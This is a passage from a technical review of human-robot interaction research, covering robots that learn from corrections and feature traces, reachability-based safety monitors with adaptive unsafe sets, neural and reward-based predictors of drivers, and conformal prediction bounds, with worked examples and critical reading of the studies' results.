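The pushes for calibration came from another 12 people, who each corrected the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during these trials. Bobu and colleagues later calculated β̂ as if the robot had known different subsets of the features. It was significantly higher when the subset included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned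 from them.

The researchers then ran a study with 12 people in which the arm did learn. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both the standard rule and the one that estimates β, without knowing how either worked. Participants first watched the faulty motion and then the correct one, so that they all taught the same preference. In the tasks with a missing feature, they also had to correct any unwanted changes the robot made.

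The main measure was regret, here the difference between the feature totals of the correct path and those of the robot's path. (The regret used earlier for automated cars compared rewards.) When the feature was missing, estimating β reduced regret significantly (p = 0.001). The weights also shifted less. With the standard rule, the arm's path could oscillate as people corrected the effects of their earlier corrections. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two rules. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule but rated the two about equally on how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted.

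This is good evidence that the rule prevents some harm, but the test conditions favoured it. Calibration used the same kind of arm and included both features that people later corrected, so the study doesn't show how well the rule would detect a push about something new. The study also didn't compare the rule with a simpler fix by Bajcsy and colleagues, which updates only the feature that changed most. That fix reduces accidental learning about known features, but it would still update one of them when the real reason for the push isn't among them.

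A clumsy push can also look like a correction made for a reason the robot can't represent. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose their actions. The robot might therefore ignore a beginner who wants the cup lower but pushes at an awkward angle.

They consider another limit more fundamental. The robot detects a missing feature only if its existing features explain the person's behaviour badly, and a richer hypothesis space makes such a poor fit less likely. With enough features, or a neural network in their place, the robot can nearly always find some preference that fits one push, and it then treats the remaining mismatch as slight noise. The remedy is a larger and more varied set of inputs, because one wrong preference is unlikely to explain them all. In the third row of the table, people could have exposed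 the mistake by demonstrating the task again with the laptop somewhere else.

### Teaching the robot the missing feature

A robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't know what the person wants. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for robots that people partly steer. When none of the goals the robot knows explains the person's steering, the robot stops assisting and hands back control. It then observes how she does the task and learns the new goal, so it can help next time. In the paper's user study, this worked better than earlier methods when the goal was new, and still performed well when the robot already knew the goal.

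In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature when β̂ falls below a threshold, whereas Merker and colleagues' robot asks about features already on its list. The person then guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is absent. To teach "too close to the laptop", for example, she starts with the arm directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

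Each of these movements is a feature trace. She doesn't have to put a number on any position, because the order is enough. A neural network φ takes the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, and produces a value for the new feature. Training adjusts the network using the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

For every pair of states in a trace, training pushes this probability towards 1 for the earlier state. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the study, provides 465 such pairs, so ten provide 4,650. The values might still cover different ranges in different traces, running from 10 down to 8 in one and from 3 down to 1 in another. Training therefore also pushes the probability towards one half for any two starting states and for any two end states.

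The software adds the finished feature to the robot's list with a weight of zero. It then updates the weights using the earlier push, which the robot's features could not explain until this one was added.

### How well people taught new features

Bobu and colleagues first tested the lessons with an expert and a real robot arm, comparing the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 positions. The network needed only four traces to learn distance to the table or the laptop. It needed more for a feature that penalised passing between two objects, and learned only its general shape.

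The researchers then tested 12 people who were new to the method. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, these participants used a cursor to drag a simulated arm around a screen. They gave ten traces for each of three features, and the results were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. But all 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who simply feels uncomfortable with what a robot is doing might not know where to start a trace.

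The researchers also measured whether the new features led to better rewards. They compared them with a neural network that learned the whole reward from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, without separate lessons about features. With one feature missing, the rewards built on feature traces were more accurate, even when the traces came from beginners using the simulator. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the expert's traces still produced better rewards overall, but the beginners' traces gave no reliable advantage, apparently because errors in several features added up. The simulator was harder to use than the real arm, so this comparison may underestimate what beginners could do with a real arm.

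### When moving the arm cannot explain the reason

Feature traces have the same weakness as the demonstrations around the body, because moving an arm changes many things at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested feature traces on a table where a cup stood next to the laptop. The traces were meant to teach the robot to avoid only the laptop, but every model they tried learned to avoid the area where both objects had been.

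Ngui and colleagues' solution is to keep the arm's motion fixed and have the person move the objects. If she drags the laptop away and leaves the cup where it is, the cup can't explain the change. One of their models, which receives the arm's position relative to each object, then learned a feature close to the true one. For that model, moving an object one way is equivalent to moving the arm the other way. Two more flexible models, which had to infer these relationships, learned to avoid too wide an area. They did better in another test, where the laptop mattered only if the arm was carrying an open cup. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so nobody has yet shown that users would know which object to move.

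A person could also tell the robot what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to turn a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" into changes to the feature list. The model can write code for a new feature, broaden a feature from laptops to all electronics, or remove one that no longer matters. Demonstrations then set the weights. In simple grid tasks, an earlier method that could only add features had a perfect reward score of 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one. The method with all three operations consistently achieved higher rewards overall than the alternatives.

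Words can also make a push easier to interpret. In a test with a robot arm, *QuickLAP* (2025) reports that the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and language combined. A version that updated the weights from language alone did about as well, at 0.043, but its language model had received a detailed description of the push, so the result doesn't show that the push was unnecessary.

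### What the timing of a correction reveals

All these methods start from what a person does once she intervenes. But she has usually been watching the robot for a while, and the moment she steps in is also evidence about what she wants. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use both kinds of evidence in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*. They analysed 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects.

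The method turns each correction into a set of comparisons. For the period after the intervention, it assumes that the person's path is better than the robot's planned path at each of 30 matching points. For the period before, it assumes that the person judged the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. Another version that was tested assumes that the behaviour improved up to some point and then got worse. A neural network learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the scores agree with as many of these comparisons as possible. The method assumes only that the corrected path is better than the planned one, not that it is a perfect demonstration.

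Nobody can observe a person's real scores, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the learned ones indirectly, by using them to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how many seconds remained before she intervened. In initial tests, comparisons from after the intervention were better for inferring the goal, with a divergence from the correct answer of 0.07, against 0.16 for the "steadily worse" comparisons. The "steadily worse" comparisons were better for predicting the timing, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. The "improving, then worse" comparisons were less accurate than the "steadily worse" ones on both tests.

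Combining the two sources worked well for both purposes, though not significantly better than the best single source for either. It also worked about equally well for people whose corrections weren't in the training data. Shuffling the order of the combined scores made the timing predictions worse, which suggests that the build-up to an intervention contains information that the individual scores don't.

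The timing test was easier than the problem a working robot would face. Every recording ended in a correction, so the software had to predict only when the person would step in, not whether she would. It was also given the true goal. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether the scores would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

Their method doesn't supply missing features either. The network scores behaviour using features the researchers chose, which describe how directly, consistently and clearly the arm moves towards a goal and how much progress it has made. If someone stops the arm because it is getting too close to her face, the "steadily worse" assumption correctly implies that she disliked the last few seconds. But the network can attribute her dislike only to the arm's movement towards its goal, so it may learn that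 she objected to the route when she would have accepted the same route a little farther from her face.

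## Safety monitors that fall back on the worst case

A robot that has lost confidence in its model of a person still has to avoid hitting her. Many robots have a safety monitor, a separate program that leaves the planner in control until a collision may become unavoidable and then takes over. A traditional monitor guards against everything people could do instead of predicting what they will do, so it needs no reward model, but it interrupts the robot constantly. Some researchers have the monitor use a learned reward to rule out unlikely actions, and go back to guarding against every possible action when the reward no longer explains the person's behaviour.

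### Working backwards from a collision

Suppose an automated car has just entered a roundabout in front of a driver who is going 3 metres per second faster. The car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the driver at 4. If both accelerate as hard as they can, she gains 10 metres on the car in two seconds. Ignoring steering, any gap of less than 10 metres is unsafe, because she could hit the car whatever it did. The unsafe set contains all the joint states in which she could force a collision.

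Software finds the unsafe set by backward reachability. It starts from the states in which the two vehicles overlap, then works back one time step at a time to the states from which the person could force an overlap. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes the calculation as

V(x) = min { g(x), maxᵣ minₕ V(x′) }

Here x is the joint state of the robot and the person, and g(x) is the safety margin, such as the distance between them, which is negative if they have collided. The robot's action r and the person's action h lead to the next state, x′. For each robot action, minₕ gives the result of the worst human action, and maxᵣ gives the least bad of these results. V(x) is therefore the smallest margin that will occur if the robot acts to keep the margin as large as possible and the person acts to make it as small as possible. The unsafe set is every state in which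 V is negative.

For two cars, the state includes at least five numbers: their relative position in two directions, their relative heading and their two speeds. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of about 41 million states, which took three hours to process. Monitors therefore usually look up V in a table that the designers calculated in advance. While V is positive, the planner can take any action. At the edge of the unsafe set, the monitor replaces the planner's action with the one that maxᵣ selected.

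This protection interrupts so often because minₕ models the person as an opponent trying to crash. Suppose an automated car and a human-driven car approach each other on a two-lane road at 15 metres per second each, with 1.5 metres between their paths. If the human driver can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, she needs about 0.8 seconds to swerve into the automated car's path. She has time to do this until the cars are about 23 metres apart, and a kerb on the other side may leave the automated car no way to avoid her. A monitor that guarded against this swerve would intervene nearly every time two cars passed.

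Monitors for robot arms have a similar problem. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* that these monitors commonly follow an industrial standard and assume that a person can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. If the arm needs half a second to stop, it has to keep a metre away even from someone who is standing still. Thumm and colleagues found that the regions a person might reach took up 7.6 times less space when they were based on how people had actually moved.

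### Shrinking the unsafe set with a learned reward

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps the max-min calculation but limits the actions over which minₕ is taken. It models a driver with a linear reward whose features cover speed, comfort, staying on a reference path, progress and avoiding collisions. The weights are learned from recorded traffic using IRL.

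The driver's best path depends on what the robot does, so the model treats the encounter as a game between a leader and a follower. A follower takes the robot's path as given and chooses a path that suits her. A leader chooses while taking into account how the robot would respond. With h and r now standing for whole paths, the noisy-rational model gives

P(h | r) ∝ exp(β R(h, r)) if she follows

P(h) ∝ exp(β R(h, r*(h))) if she leads

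where R is her reward and r*(h) is the robot's best response to her path.

The robot must estimate both her role and how well the model describes her. It assigns a probability to each of the six combinations of two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates these probabilities as it observes her driving, much as the quadcopter updated β alone. It then averages the six combinations' predictions for a list of paths she might take over the next two seconds, and drops every path with a probability of 0.001 or less. The hardest braking, strongest acceleration and sharpest steering in any remaining path become the limits for minₕ.

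In the roundabout example, suppose the robot becomes confident that the driver is a follower, and she does not speed up in any of the remaining paths. She can then gain at most 2.25 metres before the car matches her speed, so the unsafe gap shrinks from 10 metres to 2.25. If she behaves like neither a leader nor a follower, β = 0.1 becomes the most likely value and the paths become almost equally probable. Few then fall below the threshold, so the unsafe set grows back towards full size. This works only if the list of paths is fairly short, because with more than 1,000 equally likely paths, each would have a probability below the 0.001 threshold and the monitor would drop them all.

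### Results with simulated and recorded drivers

Tian and colleagues simulated three kinds of driver. The modelled drivers played the leader-follower game well, the noisy ones played it badly, and the distracted ones kept their controls fixed whatever the robot did. The table shows how many time steps per run the monitor was in control, averaged over 20 interactions for each row.

| Scenario and driver | Full unsafe set | Adaptive unsafe set | Gain in the robot's reward |
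|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout, noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway, noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

In the roundabout, the adaptive monitor overrode the planner 80% less often with modelled drivers, but hardly less often with distracted ones. (The first reduction is given as about 20% in the paper's text, which doesn't match its figures.) There were no collisions in any of these conditions, although 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%. The modelled drivers came from the same game that the monitor uses, so their results are a best case.

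Tests with parts of the method removed showed that it needs both the game and the confidence estimate. Without the confidence estimate, the robot decided whether a distracted driver was leading or following and treated that answer as certain. The monitor then took control for only 11.3 time steps per run, and the cars collided in 25% of interactions. With the confidence estimate but a model that ignored the robot's influence on the driver, there were no collisions, but overrides rose to 24.7 time steps per run even with modelled drivers, slightly more than with the full unsafe set. This model couldn't account for drivers slowing down to let the robot in, so the confidence estimate stayed low.

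The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers, treating one car in each pair as the robot. They compared the two monitors' unsafe sets with the smallest one their method could produce, which they calculated from the hardest braking, acceleration and steering the other driver went on to use. The adaptive sets were much closer in size to this minimum than the full sets were, and the recorded drivers entered them less often. But the drivers sometimes entered even the smallest set, so such a monitor would still interrupt some ordinary human driving.

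An average size above the minimum doesn't establish that the adaptive sets are safe, though Tian and colleagues find it reassuring. A set can be larger than necessary in most encounters and still leave out the one action that causes a crash. The replay also couldn't show whether an override would have helped, because neither car could react to it.

### When confidence drops too late

A smaller unsafe set lets the robot enter states from which it can no longer avoid the worst case. Suppose the car in the roundabout is confident that the driver is a follower, and accepts a gap of 5 metres. If she then accelerates as hard as she can, she reaches the car in about 1.2 seconds, even if it accelerates at once. The monitor may detect that its model was wrong and restore the full 10-metre limit, but the gap is already shorter than that. In the bookshop example, Bajcsy and colleagues found that losing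 confidence in a model could take more than two seconds.

The distracted drivers were a relatively easy test because they ignored the robot from the beginning, so its confidence could fall before it accepted a small gap. A driver who gives way at first and then changes her mind would be a harder test, as would one whose behaviour happens to fit the wrong reward. The person in the cup study who avoided the laptop while thinking about her own body produced high confidence in the wrong explanation. A monitor could similarly have high confidence that a driver is making room for the robot when she is slowing down to read a road sign.

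### The same idea with a neural predictor

A confidence estimate can also adjust a predictor that doesn't use a reward function. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) used Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts each vehicle's acceleration and steering from its recent motion, its neighbours and a map. The network gives a bell curve for each control at each moment over the next three seconds. Nakamura and Bansal divide the variance of each curve by the confidence β. The prediction is unchanged at β = 1, and each curve is about 5.8 times as wide at their lowest value, 0.03. The robot compares the driver's latest action with the narrow and wide curves, and moves β towards the value that fits better.

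Their software then calculates a forward reachable tube, which contains every state the driver could reach within three seconds using actions in the predicted range. The automated car brakes if its own path comes within 1.5 metres of any position in the tube. This calculation leaves out the automated car's ability to dodge, so it tends to be more cautious than backward reachability for the same range of actions. A second neural network learned the tubes for many ranges in advance, and each check took about 4 milliseconds.

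Nakamura and Bansal tested the method in two scenes from recorded traffic, with the automated car approaching at 21 metres per second.

| What the other driver did | Danger detected with adaptive β | Danger detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Made a U-turn from the far right lane | 52 m before the stop line | 10 m before |
| Drove past a stop sign | 48 m before | 6 m before |

With adaptive β, the robot car stopped safely in both scenes with moderate braking. Without it, the car braked as hard as it could and still crashed. In the second scene, the other driver was surrounded by stationary cars, so the network predicted that she would stay put too. As soon as she moved, the robot car's confidence in the network dropped.

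These are good illustrations but weak evidence. The researchers chose the scenes because such manoeuvres were rare in the data, and tuned the lowest β by hand until the car was safe in both. They didn't report how often the car would brake unnecessarily in normal traffic.

The fallback is also less cautious than it sounds. To turn each bell curve into a fixed range, Nakamura and Bansal keep only the middle 7.5% of its probability. Even at β = 0.03, the range covers only about 41% of the probability in the network's original prediction. The tube partly compensates by allowing the driver to hold the most extreme action in the range for three seconds. But an action the network considered only moderately unlikely can still fall outside the range.

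### Planning for what the robot will learn

Another way to deal with late detection is to include the robot's learning in the reachability calculation. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider an automated car that doesn't know whether someone crossing a highway is walking or riding a Segway, a self-balancing scooter. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction. When the probability of one type falls below 20%, the car stops protecting against actions only that type could take, and resumes if the probability recovers.

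The state x in the formula for V now includes the robot's beliefs as well as everyone's positions. The calculation therefore accounts for how quickly the person could change those beliefs, and for the possibility that she hides her type until the car is committed. The guarantee holds if she never does anything the car has ruled out at that moment. The researchers tested what happens when she does, using simulated people who mostly tried to cause a crash. The table shows how often the car hit the person or left the road in 1,000 runs.

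| Calculation and behaviour | Car that learns | Car that always protects against both types |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, person stays within the limits | 0% | 0% |
| Exact, person breaks them | 3.3% | 0% |
| Learned, person stays within the limits | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Learned, person breaks them | 36.4% | 8.1% |

The exact calculation used a simplified problem with five dimensions, in which the car that learned finished in 4.7 seconds and the other in 6.3. The larger problem also included nine places the person might be heading for, which brought it to 18 dimensions, too many for a grid. The researchers trained neural networks instead, and even the car that protected against both types then crashed or left the road. It was also so cautious that in most runs it did not finish within 10 seconds. Against an ordinary noisy-rational person, the car that learned failed in only 0.5% of runs, so the 36.4%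 figure applies to a person who is trying to deceive it.

A later study by Hu measured how much safety depends on the inferred limits. In 20,000 runs of the larger problem, the person went outside the limits in 475, and 338 of those runs (71%) ended in failure. When the person stayed within them, the failure rate was only 0.5%. Hu then trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference was likely to fail. It rejected about 5% of situations, and in those a car could return control to its driver or use a more cautious monitor. In 20,000 runs from the remaining situations, failures fell from 438 to 107, and the inference was wrong in 101 of those 107 failures.

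### Keeping the worst case but planning around it

A robot can also reduce interruptions without relying on a model of the person. Yang and colleagues keep the full unsafe set, but their planner penalises every path that enters it, so the car tends to choose paths that won't need an override. A monitor still checks each action and makes the smallest change that keeps the car out of the unsafe set. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies the same minimal-change principle to a system that assists human racing drivers, so that they keep as much control as possible.

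Yang and colleagues simulated 100 U-turns in front of oncoming drivers who gave way, ignored the car or sped up to block it. Their car completed every turn without a collision, in 4.7 seconds on average. A planner that used the same unsafe set mainly to reject paths and trigger overrides also avoided collisions, but completed 80% of the turns and took 7.4 seconds. The two planners generate paths differently, so the new planner's penalty may not explain the whole improvement. The new planner is still too slow for real traffic. It needed 0.78 seconds for each decision, while the simulation moved forward in steps of 0.1 seconds.

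The "worst case" still depends on assumptions about people. The calculation limited oncoming drivers to turning at 10 degrees per second, while the automated car could turn at 60. The simulated drivers stayed within their limits, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone swerved harder. The 2 metres per second in the standard for robot arms is also an assumption, and a person running towards the arm would exceed it.

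### Sensing, dynamics and time

Tian and colleagues assume that the robot measures both vehicles' states accurately. Small errors need only a small margin. If the driver in the roundabout is going 3.1 metres per second faster than the car instead of 3, the unsafe gap grows from 10 metres to 10.2. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian is more serious, because the monitor then uses the wrong limits on what the cyclist can do. The monitor can't protect someone the sensors miss entirely. Thumm and colleagues address part of this problem by checking for camera images and movements unlike those in the training data. When the software finds any, it temporarily relies on its earlier predictions.

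The calculation also requires a model of how the vehicles respond to their controls. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, consider errors of 10–18% realistic for models of small vehicles. Covering every model within that range took 0.46 seconds in their test. They cut this to 0.15 seconds by looking for the single model that would bring the other vehicle closest to the robot. The result fell short of the full calculation by up to 4.8%, so a robot using it would need an extra safety margin.

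Larger errors can arise on slippery roads. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) points out that near the limit of a tyre's grip, modest changes in grip can alter which states a car can recover from. It also notes that a neural network only approximates the true values of V, so the states it rates as safe aren't certified safe.

A calculation that looks two seconds ahead guarantees safety for only two seconds. In the roundabout, a gap of 11 metres is just outside the unsafe set. If the driver accelerates as hard as she can for one second, the gap falls to 7 metres and she is closing at 5 metres per second, so she could hit the car within the next two seconds whatever the car does. The monitor that Thumm and colleagues use for robot arms avoids this problem by approving a movement only if the arm could then stop completely before anyone could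 reach it. If the next movement fails this test, the arm carries out the stop that the monitor has already checked. This works because a stationary arm is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind.

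## Predicting people without a reward, and bounding the error statistically

A robot can also predict people without a reward, using a pattern-based predictor, usually a neural network, that learns directly from recordings. This predictor has no hand-picked features and no β, so it can't fail because someone gave the collision feature the wrong shape. But it learns only from the recordings, and a robot often needs to predict how people will react to something that no recording contains.

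### Merging in front of a driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared the two approaches in a simulated merge. An automated car is in the middle of three lanes, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. A human driver approaches from behind. The car does best if it merges left in front of her, because she will slow down to make room and waiting for her to pass would lose time.

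The simulated driver chose her actions by maximising a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the other car and progress along the road. The reward-based predictor used the same features and learned the weights with IRL. The direct predictor was a neural network that predicted what she would do next from both cars' recent movements and the automated car's plan. Both predictors learned first from recordings of her driving alone, then from recordings in which the automated car drove near her at a constant speed.

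With the reward-based predictor, the car merged in front of the human driver from the start, before it had any data on how she reacted to it. The reward fitted to recordings of solo driving gave some weight to avoiding collisions, which was enough for the planner to predict that she would slow down. The direct predictor had no examples of her reacting to anyone, so its predictions hardly changed with the car's plan, and the car waited for her to pass.

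Neither more data of the same kind nor new data collected as the car drove helped the direct predictor. The car never merged in front of the human driver, so it never recorded the reaction that would have made merging look worthwhile. The direct predictor caught up with the reward-based one only when the researchers added recordings of a car performing the best manoeuvre, and it then needed about ten times as much data. A car that learned to drive by trial and error, with no model of the driver, used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

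This was a favourable test for the reward-based predictor, because the simulated driver was built from the features the predictor used. Swamy and colleagues also acknowledge that the predictor could have got stuck in the same way if its initial weight on avoiding collisions had been zero.

### When a wrong prediction helps

The researchers then changed the driver so that the reward-based predictor's assumptions were wrong. For example, they gave her blind spots, had her plan only one step ahead, or made her want to stay in front of automated cars. The reward-based predictor still did better when data were scarce. With enough suitable data, the direct predictor matched it in most cases but didn't surpass it.

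Accuracy doesn't explain this result. The reward-based predictor wrongly expected the driver who wanted to stay in front to slow down a lot. The car's planner looked only a few steps ahead, and over that short time merging was worthwhile only if she slowed down. The wrong prediction therefore made the car merge, which earned it more reward over the whole drive. Wrongly expecting a driver to give way also causes the crash in the left-turn example, so this lucky combination of errors is a poor reason to choose a predictor. Swamy and colleagues expect direct predictors to do better on average once they have enough data.

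Without retraining, the reward-based predictor also tended to cope better when the driver changed, partly because several of the changed drivers were slower, which made merging easier. None of these tests involved people. The result about data is therefore the most convincing, because it has a clear cause: a direct predictor can't learn a reaction that the robot never provokes.

### Copying drivers

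Direct predictors can also fail on ordinary driving. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* describes fitting three neural networks to the German highway recordings that Siebinga and colleagues used, then letting each network drive in simulated traffic. For comparison, the researchers ran three traditional traffic models, which follow fixed rules for keeping a gap and changing lanes, and a driver that accelerated and steered at random.

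| Simulated driver | Crashed | Left the road | Mismatch with recorded driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based models | 0–0.06% | 0% | 0.23–0.31 |
| Network that outputs one action | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Network that outputs a range of actions | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
| Network that also weighs recent movements and interactions | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random driver | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |

The last column is the KL divergence between simulated and recorded driving, based on speeds, accelerations, gaps and closing speeds. The network that matched the recordings best on this measure crashed in most runs, and even the random driver matched them better than the rule-based models did. The measure compares how often each speed or gap occurs overall, so it can miss whether a driver brakes at the right moment.

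Small errors also build up. A network that steers slightly wrong reaches a position that no recorded driver was in, where its next action is likely to be worse. Swamy and colleagues cite a result that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. The reward-based drivers in the earlier highway study had a similar problem, and 42% of them crashed or left the road. The two studies show that removing the reward doesn't by itself produce a realistic driver, but their figures can't be used to judge which approach is safer because the simulations were different.

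### Learning a person's habits

Another option is to keep the reward and learn how a particular person departs from it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work each day by a slightly longer route than necessary. If the robot knows her reward and β is fixed, the noisy-rational model treats each day's choice as independent, so after four days on the longer route it still predicts the shorter one.

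Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward that someone following it can expect:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Good policies are still more probable than bad ones, but the person now sticks to one policy, so each action is evidence about what she will do next time.

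For example, suppose route A takes 11 minutes and route B takes 10, with one point lost per minute and β = 1. Suppose also that only two policies are possible, taking A on 90% of days or taking B on 90% of days. Their expected rewards for one day are −10.9 and −10.1, so the policy that favours A starts with a probability of 31%. Bayes' rule then gives these predictions for the next day.

| Days observed, all on route A | Chance of A, noisy-rational model | Chance of A, policy distribution |
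|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 35% |
| 1 | 27% | 74% |
| 4 | 27% | 90% |

Lowering β can only make a person's options closer to equally likely, whereas a distribution over policies lets the robot become confident that she will repeat an odd action.

Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes the current situation and a list of random numbers, where each list produces a different policy. Training, which needs no human data, rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from each other. During the task, the software works out which lists fit the person's actions so far.

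In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, the method predicted real players far better than the noisy-rational model did, and about as well as a network trained on a large amount of human play in the same kitchen. It adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. A program that used these predictions to cooperate with a simulated player also did better than one that used the noisy-rational model.

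The method assumes that people act almost optimally and that the robot already knows the reward, which is reasonable in a game with a stated score. The robot could also learn the wrong habit. If someone walks around a spill several times, the robot may correctly predict her next detour, but it will keep predicting detours after the floor has been mopped.

### A robot that learned to back away

Some robots now skip the prediction too and learn their own movements directly from demonstrations. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 164 hours of demonstrations in which a pair of robot arms, remotely controlled by human operators, shares a workspace with a person. They used the recordings to train two existing vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements.

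In one task, the robot sorts cans while a person sorts bottles from the same table. In another, they pack separate boxes side by side. Song and colleagues counted a conflict whenever the person's arm entered the space where the robot was working. The model π0.5 backed away in all 92 conflicts across the two tasks, while GR00T N1.6 backed away in 89% of conflicts in the first task and 95% in the second. Versions trained on demonstrations with nobody else present collided much more often.

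However, the demonstrations had to contain the right reaction. In an early version of the sorting task, the operators stopped the arms when someone approached, and the robot trained on these recordings frequently hit people. It learned to avoid them only after the operators began pulling the arms back instead.

The researchers then had two people stand side by side and take turns sorting the bottles, sometimes with overlapping movements. π0.5 had trained with only one person at a time, but it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once.

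This is a good result for a situation outside the training data, but the numbers are small. Two collisions in 46 conflicts are compatible with a true rate as high as 15%, and no collisions in 92 conflicts is compatible with a rate of about 3%. The totals therefore don't prove that a second person made the robot more dangerous. The circumstances of the two collisions are more informative, because they match the one pattern that the demonstrations couldn't contain. Song and colleagues don't report how many conflicts involved simultaneous movement, so the failure rate for that pattern could be much higher than 2 in 46.

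A robot like this has no reward model that could fit the person badly, but it also makes no explicit prediction of what she will do. A safety monitor therefore can't compare predictions with her actual behaviour, or use past prediction errors to decide how much room to leave her.

### Turning past errors into a region

Conformal prediction is a method for statistically bounding the error in a robot's predictions about people. It works with any predictor, including one based on a reward, and doesn't require the predictor to be right about why people act.

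Suppose a robot predicts where people will be in one second. The designers test it on 19 cases that they didn't use for training and measure how far each prediction was from the person's real position. From smallest to largest, the errors are 5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 24, 27, 30, 33, 38, 45, 60 and 95 centimetres.

They want a circle around the next prediction that contains the person 90% of the time. With n past errors and an acceptable miss rate m, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

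k = (1 − m)(n + 1), rounded up

Here k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 60 centimetres. The robot therefore draws a circle with a radius of 60 centimetres around the next predicted position and keeps out of it.

This works because the new error will be the 20th in the collection. If nothing distinguishes it from the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls outside the circle only if it is one of the two largest, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of happening.

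| Chosen rate | Error that sets the radius | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16th smallest | 38 cm |
| 90% | 18th smallest | 60 cm |
| 95% | 19th smallest | 95 cm |
| 99% | 20th smallest, which doesn't exist | No limit |

A 99% rate requires at least 99 past errors, and a 99.99% rate requires at least 9,999. The circles are still valid when the predictor is bad, but they are so large that the robot may freeze.

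### What the rate depends on

The argument holds only if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 errors is equally probable. A person who starts behaving in a new way breaks this assumption. Suppose she begins to run and every error doubles. The 60-centimetre circle then contains her only when the error would normally have been 30 centimetres or less, which is true of 14 of the 19 past errors. The real rate drops from 90% to about 74%, and the calculation does not reveal the change.

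The robot's own driving can also break the assumption. The designers measured the 19 errors before the robot started keeping out of the circles. Avoiding the circles changes its path, and people may respond by stepping aside, stopping or cutting in front, so the new errors come from encounters unlike the old ones. Successive errors for the same person aren't interchangeable either, because a large error will probably be followed by another a moment later.

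Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is a rate over many predictions and many sets of past errors, not necessarily the chance that the person now in front of the robot will stay inside her circle. Suppose nine people in ten walk straight on and always stay inside their circles, while the tenth always turns and leaves. The circles then achieve the promised 90% rate even though they fail every time someone turns. If the robot meets most of its danger when people turn, that rate is little evidence that it is safe.

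### Regions around a person beside a robot arm

Thumm and colleagues built a monitor for robot arms that uses conformal prediction to calculate how far each part of a person's body might move. A neural network uses camera images to predict the positions of 13 joints at ten moments over the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates how uncertain each position is.

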